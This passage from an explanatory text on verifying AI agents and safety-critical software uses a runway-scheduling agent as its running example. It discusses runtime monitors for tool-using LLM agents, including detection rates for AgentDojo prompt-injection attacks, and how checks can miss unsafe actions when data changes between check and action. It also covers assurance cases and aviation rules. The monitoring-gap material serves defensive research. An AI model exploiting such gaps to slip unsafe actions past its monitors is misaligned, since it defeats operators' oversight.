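The systems above use rules written for particular tasks. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few general rules would work across many tasks. They replayed runs that others had recorded through MonPoly, an existing monitor that checks temporal logic rules involving data and time limits. No agent ran during the study, so the results show when a monitor would raise an alarm, but not how an agent would respond.

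Each of the five rules requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails or documents is meant to redirect the agent. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o and 71.8% of the 483 recorded attacks in another set, STAC. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

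The problem was in the logs, which lacked the facts the rules depend on, rather than in the monitor. Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, raised exactly the same alarms on STAC. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" raised an alarm on every payment. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where payments are routine, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also raised alarms on 79.2% of harmless runs.

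A more specific rule did better by raising an alarm only when a payment went to someone who had not appeared earlier in the account records. Compared with the general payment rule, it reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%.

AgentDojo's approvals are missing because its user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything after that, so better record-keeping alone would not have supplied them. In τ-bench's customer-service tasks, where the conversation continues throughout, the researchers found an explicit approval before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

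None of the three benchmarks in the study recorded times, only the order of events. Kekatos and colleagues therefore had to write their own logs to demonstrate timed rules. In one, MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after the owner's consent but flagged the same export after 48 hours, because consent expired after 24. They propose recording twelve fields for every event:

- the time, the actor, the tool and the action
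- the object, the recipient and the source of the data
- identifiers for the approval and the session
- the state before and after the event
- how far the source can be trusted

The runway agent would need most of these, in addition to the notice times discussed earlier.

Results on a third benchmark, R-Judge, depended heavily on the rules. It contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe records. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. When Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts from the benchmark's own list of risks, those contracts flagged 87% of the unsafe records and about 3% of the safe ones. An operator would have to write such rules without knowing which risks the agent will meet, so the second result may overstate how well they would work in practice.

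### Notices that change before an action takes effect

A monitor can check an action correctly and still allow something unsafe if the facts change before the action takes effect. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process alters the data the tools use, but in the runway example the notice feed alters it. For example, the closure notice could arrive just after the monitor approves a landing on runway 27 at 0900 but before the schedule records it.

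*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to guard against this. The tests used sixteen operations on computer systems, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and changed the data after the agent read it but before it acted. Some changes made the action unsafe, such as a revoked approval, while others were harmless, such as a new entry in an audit record. The first three checks below happen in the same step as the action.

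| Check | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe actions, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0% |
| Has this record's version number changed? | 80% | 0% |
| Do the action's stated conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |
| Same conditions, checked in a separate step beforehand | 0% | 45.5% |

The last method was no better than no check, because the researchers deliberately made each change in the gap between the check and the action. When changes came at random times, the method let through at most 0.2% unsafe actions, because the gap was very short.

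The second and third checks can give different results when a notice is replaced. At 1500, the agent proposes a landing on runway 27 at 1630, after the closure ends. A replacement notice arrives before the landing enters the schedule. If the new notice extends the closure to 1800, both checks block the landing. If it only corrects a spelling mistake, the version check still blocks the landing, but the condition check allows it.

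However, a condition check protects only against the hazards its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions omitted, and the check let all five through. In one, an approval had expired after the agent read it. The version check caught that case because the expiry changed the record. For the runway agent, the conditions have to include every part of the earlier definition of "in force". A version check is a reasonable fallback for notices whose conditions nobody has fully encoded.

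The monitor should also record for itself which version of a notice the agent read. In tests that relied on the version number supplied by the language model, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions because some models gave the wrong number. When the software recorded the number, no decisions led to unsafe actions.

If notices and landings are stored in separate database tables, the monitor can also miss a notice that is added while it checks a landing. Zheng and colleagues studied the equivalent case of deleting a file while another program adds a reference to it. Even a deletion command that looked for references missed the new one in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped. The failures stopped when both operations had to take the same lock, so that one finished before the other checked anything. With such a lock, the monitor blocks the landing if a new notice arrives before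 the landing enters the schedule, and the two-minute rule applies if the notice arrives afterwards.

The information an agent receives about a blocked action affects what it proposes next. In tests with four small models, agents that learned only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. When the message gave the failed condition and its current value, they tried it again 1.6% of the time. The guard would block the repeated attempts anyway, but an agent with two minutes to move a flight off a closing runway does not have time for many of them.

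## Choosing methods and combining their evidence

Beyer and Lemberger (2017), in *Software Verification*, directly compared how well testing and model checking find bugs in C programs. They gave six test generators and four model checkers the same 1,490 programs, each with a known bug, and allowed each tool 15 minutes of processor time per program.

| Tools | Bugs found in all 1,490 programs | Bugs found in the 1,115 that compile |
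|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 292 | 292 |
| Best test generator (KLEE) | 826 | 826 |
| Best model checker (ESBMC-incr) | 949 | 830 |
| All test generators together | 887 | 887 |
| All model checkers together | 1,092 | 930 |
| All ten tools together | 1,176 | 1,014 |

The best model checker found 15% more bugs than the best test generator, but nearly all of its lead came from programs that nobody could run because parts were missing, such as device drivers without their operating system. On complete programs, the two found almost the same number of bugs. Using both kinds of tool helped more than choosing the better one.

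*Six Years Later* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2024) analysed the results of two 2023 competitions and found that the order had reversed. The best test generator, VeriFuzz, found 964 of 1,173 bugs, compared with 667 for the best model checker, PeSCo. Programs derived from hardware designs accounted for 210 of the 297-bug difference. On the other 679 programs, the test generators combined found more than 650 bugs, as did the model checkers combined.

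VeriFuzz combines random variation of inputs with bounded model checking, which explores every run up to a limited length. FuSeBMC combines the same two methods. It won the latest competition overall, according to Beyer (2026) in *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing*, and scored 1,486 out of 1,895 in the bug-finding category, compared with 331 for plain random testing.

The methods can also check each other's results. One program in the 2024 paper averages two numbers, each stored in a single byte. With 62 and 224, the sum is 286, which a byte stores as 30, so the average is computed as 15. A model checker can find those two values by reasoning about the code, and another tool can turn them into a test and run it. Of PeSCo's 667 bug reports, 475 passed this check. Many of the others lacked the exact input values.

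These figures measure only bug-finding, but a model checker can sometimes also prove a program correct. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that a separate competition for verifiers awards 2 points for a correct proof and deducts 32 for a wrong one, so one wrong proof cancels sixteen correct ones. That ratio seems sensible for safety work, where people stop looking for a fault once they believe a proof.

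None of the competition's programs was an agent, and developers can tune their tools to those programs. The results support using both kinds of tool on an agent's ordinary code, but they cannot show which method works best on a language model.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) uses three methods to estimate how often a robot succeeds in handing a table leg to a person. The robot picks up the leg, offers it, and lets go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. The researchers had set target success rates of 60% for research use and 95% for a more demanding standard.

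| Stage | Success rate | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|
| First probabilistic model | Almost 100% | The model had no way for the robot to drop the leg |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% | The simulated gripper dropped the leg far too often |
| Trials with ten people, 100 runs | 88% | Sensors caused ten failures and the gripper two |
| Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% | The robot's control program crashed once |
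| Corrected model | 88.0% | The success rate had depended on how the model treated repeated sensor readings |

The last correction was the least obvious. The researchers first put the measured sensor error rates into the model, and the result stayed near 100%. The model let the robot read its sensors again and again until they agreed, so a single error hardly mattered. But the measured rates counted whole handovers that failed because of a sensor, not single readings. Once the model allowed one reading per handover, the calculation became

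0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

for the pull sensor, the location sensor, the gripper and the control program.

The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted the simulator and the model to match failure rates from the same 100 trials. The earlier disagreements were more informative because they exposed a failure missing from the model, a badly tuned gripper in the simulator and a crash that neither the model nor the human trials had shown. The conclusion that the robot misses the 95% target rests mainly on the trials, which are sufficient because a robot that met the target would fail 12 or more times in 100 less than 1% of the time.

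The methods still gave different results for another requirement, that the robot hand over the leg whenever the person is ready. The robot met it in all 446 simulated cases but in only 88 of 98 real ones. The likely reason is that the simulator's check started only when the sensors reported the person ready, while in the trials an observer judged readiness. If the sensors missed that a person was ready, the failed handover counted only in the trials.

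Simulation can also miss the fault, as it did with the aircraft agent's outdated fuel belief. When two methods disagree, engineers should find out why before they change either one, because adjusting the model until the numbers match may hide a real fault.

### Five questions for choosing a method

An agent's steps usually vary too much for one method to suit them all, so it helps to ask these questions about each step.

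1. **Can someone state the property exactly?** If not, no tool can prove it. People have to judge examples, or the engineers have to find a narrower property that they can state, such as "every flight receives a landing time" in place of "the plan is sensible".
2. **Can engineers read the component that decides?** Explicit plans and ordinary code suit model checking and deductive proof. A language model or a large neural network needs testing, and separate code should check its output.
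3. **Is the environment bounded?** A proof can cover every possible input if the engineers can describe them all, for example as any start time and any end time. If the inputs include any text that an airport might write, the engineers must restrict them or rely on samples.
4. **Can something stop a violation in time?** If so, a monitor can enforce the rule, though a deadline also needs an alarm and somebody who can respond. Blocking may also cost money and unfinished tasks.
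5. **Is a known failure rate acceptable?** If so, random tests from expected use can support a limit on it. If violations must never happen, the engineers need a proof, or a monitor whose own code they have proved correct. When neither is possible, the agent should not have the authority to take that action.

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports similar advice from a seminar of industry and university experts. The experts thought that formal methods suited decision-making, route planning and monitors, but that formal models of whole neural networks were unlikely to become feasible. They also said that a formal proof is valid only in a particular context, which someone has to identify and record.

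Here are the answers for the runway agent, assuming that a language model reads notices and proposes landing times:

| Step | Method | Evidence | Remaining assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the notice | Ordinary code for coded fields; a language model for free text, tested on a random sample | An upper limit on the error rate | Future notices resemble the sample | Two separate readings disagree, or a controller corrects one |
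| Deciding if it is in force | Deductive proof | A machine-checked proof for every notice and minute | The encoded fields and the clock are right | The agent lists a runway as open while the airport reports it closed |
| Planning | A monitor that blocks forbidden landings, plus scenario tests | A proof about the monitor; a measured rate of flights that receive a time | Every scheduling request goes through the monitor | Blocked requests or waiting flights increase |
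| Flying the plan | Simulation, then flight tests | Measured landing times and distances | The tests cover the weather and traffic that the aircraft will meet | Aircraft land earlier or later than the tested margin |
| Replanning after a change | Model checking of the order of events, plus timed tests | A proof that each conflict starts a replanning attempt; measured response times | Notices and delay reports arrive | A conflict lasts more than two minutes |

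The proof in the planning row holds whatever the language model proposes. If a rational agent made the proposals instead, a model checker could also examine the plans that lead to each one. Reading the notice is the hardest step to verify, because it has no exact property to check, no component whose internals can be read, and no bounded set of inputs.

### The assurance case and its weakest link

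An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, uses this structure to combine simulation with model checking for aircraft that fly with fewer pilots.

For the runway agent, the case might look like this:

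- **Main claim:** the agent protects the runway under all but a small, stated share of closure notices.
  - **Delivery:** notices arrive within five minutes. *Evidence:* 3,000 randomly chosen notices arrived on time.
  - **Reading:** the agent's record of each notice matches the notice. *Evidence:* the agent read 300 randomly chosen closure notices correctly.
  - **Decision:** given a correct record, the code knows when the closure applies. *Evidence:* a proof.
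  - **Enforcement:** no forbidden landing enters the schedule, and the agent or a controller resolves every later conflict. *Evidence:* a proof about the monitor, timed tests and drills with controllers.

The bound for tests without a failure limits the reading error rate to about 1% and the delivery error rate to about 0.1%. The chance of at least one error is therefore at most their sum, about 1.1%. This holds even if late notices are also the hardest to read, whereas multiplying the success rates would require the two errors to be independent. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

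At an airport with 100 closures a year, 1.1% means about one unprotected closure a year. The proofs add nothing to that figure as long as their assumptions hold, but the timed tests and drills will add to it. Spending another year proving the scheduling code correct would not reduce it. Taking the runway and the exception from the coded fields of a digital notice would be far more useful, because ordinary code would then replace the language model at that step.

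Suppose the language model records a closure of runway 09/27 as a closure of 07/25. The proved code correctly calculates when 07/25 is closed. The agent then schedules a flight to land on runway 27 at 0900, and the monitor allows it. The aircraft now has a landing time on a closed runway, although every proof is still valid. The monitor appears in the assurance case as a second line of defence, but it cannot catch this error because its only source is the same record that the proved code uses. Separately comparing that record with the original notice would protect against the error.

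Controllers and crews would probably notice many such errors, but the safety case can rely on this only if someone has tested how often they do, with the screens and time they will have in operation. Human checks can fail, as when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

An assurance case can also mislead if its writers look only for supporting evidence. The last column of the runway table partly addresses this by committing the operator in advance to what would count as evidence against each claim. If such evidence appears, the operator should treat the claim as unresolved again.

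### What to redo after a change

Experts at Troubitsyna and colleagues' seminar concluded that the safety case for an autonomous system has to be updated as the system changes and as its use produces new data. They wanted software that identifies which parts of a safety case a change affects, but found that companies disagree on what a safety case should contain. Some researchers treat it as a model for a computer to evaluate, others as a document for people to read.

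A case that records the assumptions behind each claim makes this work easier. For the runway agent:

| Change | What to redo | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model | Reading tests and scenario tests | Proofs about the date code and the monitor |
| A new exemption, such as rescue helicopters | Review of the translated rule, affected proofs, the monitor's rule and the test oracles | Delivery measurements; reading tests for fields that stay the same |
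| A new notice format | The code that extracts fields, its tests and the sample of notices | The proof about the date code, if the new fields still meet its precondition |
| A move to another airport | Error rates, delay data, flight tests and the environment model | Proofs that cover every notice and runway |

Even a small change of format deserves care. For example, allowing a closure period to run past midnight would break the date function's precondition.

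Proofs have an advantage here because a computer can recheck them after each edit. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Airbus built its proof tool into its ordinary development process for this reason. The company found that proving small units of code took less effort overall than testing them, mainly because it reduced maintenance work.

### What aviation accepts in place of tests

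Developers of aircraft software normally follow the standard DO-178C, which requires them to show that the program meets each of its requirements and that their tests exercise the program's structure. A supplement, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, allows formal proof to replace some of those tests. A standards catalogue still lists the 2011 edition as current.

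A proof has no test runs whose coverage anyone could measure, so DO-333 substitutes four other checks. Applied to the function that decides if a notice is in force, they would be:

- **Every requirement has evidence.** The developer proves the postcondition and justifies each assumption, such as the order of the start and end times.
- **The requirements are complete.** They specify an answer for every notice and every minute. This does not reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.
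- **Data flows only where intended.** The answer depends on the notice and the time, and not, for instance, on the airline.
- **There is no extra code.** A person reviews the function for code that no requirement explains, because DO-333 does not accept a formal tool for this check.

The developer must also show that properties of the source code still hold for the compiled program that the aircraft runs, since a compiler could introduce an error. Tests on the real hardware remain necessary.

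Airbus used proof in place of some unit tests on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Airbus began doing this before DO-333 existed, and *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) notes that persuading the authorities had not been trivial. Dassault engineers tried proof on flight-control programs of about 50,000 lines to show that abnormal inputs could not break a few hundred stated conditions. One tool proved about 85% of the conditions by tracking the range of each value, and the engineers used deductive proof for the rest. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* page describes DO-333 as a great improvement but says developers will probably need more guidance, so NASA commissioned worked examples.

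This route suits the runway agent's date code and monitor but not the language model, because nobody can trace the model's parameters to separate requirements. Alves and colleagues identify another gap: traditional aircraft certification deals with safety problems partly by handing control back to a pilot, which is impossible when an agent replaces the pilot.

### Rules for AI in aircraft and cars

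European aviation rules for AI were still at the proposal stage in late 2026. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and are intended to maintain the current level of safety. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) presented the 2025 proposal alongside a proposed third issue of its guidance on AI. Developers can use these documents to plan, but cannot yet certify an agent under them.

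The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a non-binding plan, separates systems that stop learning before deployment from those that continue to learn in service. The second kind is harder to certify because evidence about the system may no longer apply after it has learned more.

Many countries share car regulations hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways. Approval requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety work and tests on tracks and public roads, but not formal proof. UNECE has since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving, centred on a safety case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance approval, and the regulator investigates and seeks recalls afterwards, as it did with Waymo.

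Some engineers consider such demands too expensive. Moy and Ledinot report that aircraft projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. This spending has produced a good record. Between 1992, when the previous version of the standard appeared, and 2013, nobody attributed a death to aircraft software failing to implement its requirements. That record excludes deaths caused by software that correctly implemented dangerous requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a flight-control function acted as designed on readings from one faulty sensor.

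Others find the rules too weak for autonomous systems. Fisher and colleagues observed in 2020 that most standards had little or nothing on autonomy or uncertainty, and that nobody could yet turn the written standards into specifications that a tool could check. The experts at the 2024 seminar criticized ISO 21448, one of the main standards for automated driving, as notoriously ambiguous about machine learning. They also found no agreed way to connect the measured accuracy of a learned component to the safety of the whole vehicle.

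Both complaints have some force, but they apply to different parts of an agent. Language models are making proofs about ordinary code cheaper, which weakens the cost objection, so authorities could reasonably ask for more proof there. Nobody yet knows how to obtain the missing evidence for a language model that reads notices, and stricter paperwork would not produce it. Until somebody does, a regulator could limit what the model may do without a separate check. Bailey reports that EASA's proposal allows controlled experiments with AI where the risk is lower, which leaves room for this approach. A runway agent could start by advising a controller who also reads every notice, and its disagreements with the controller would supply the missing data on reading errors.
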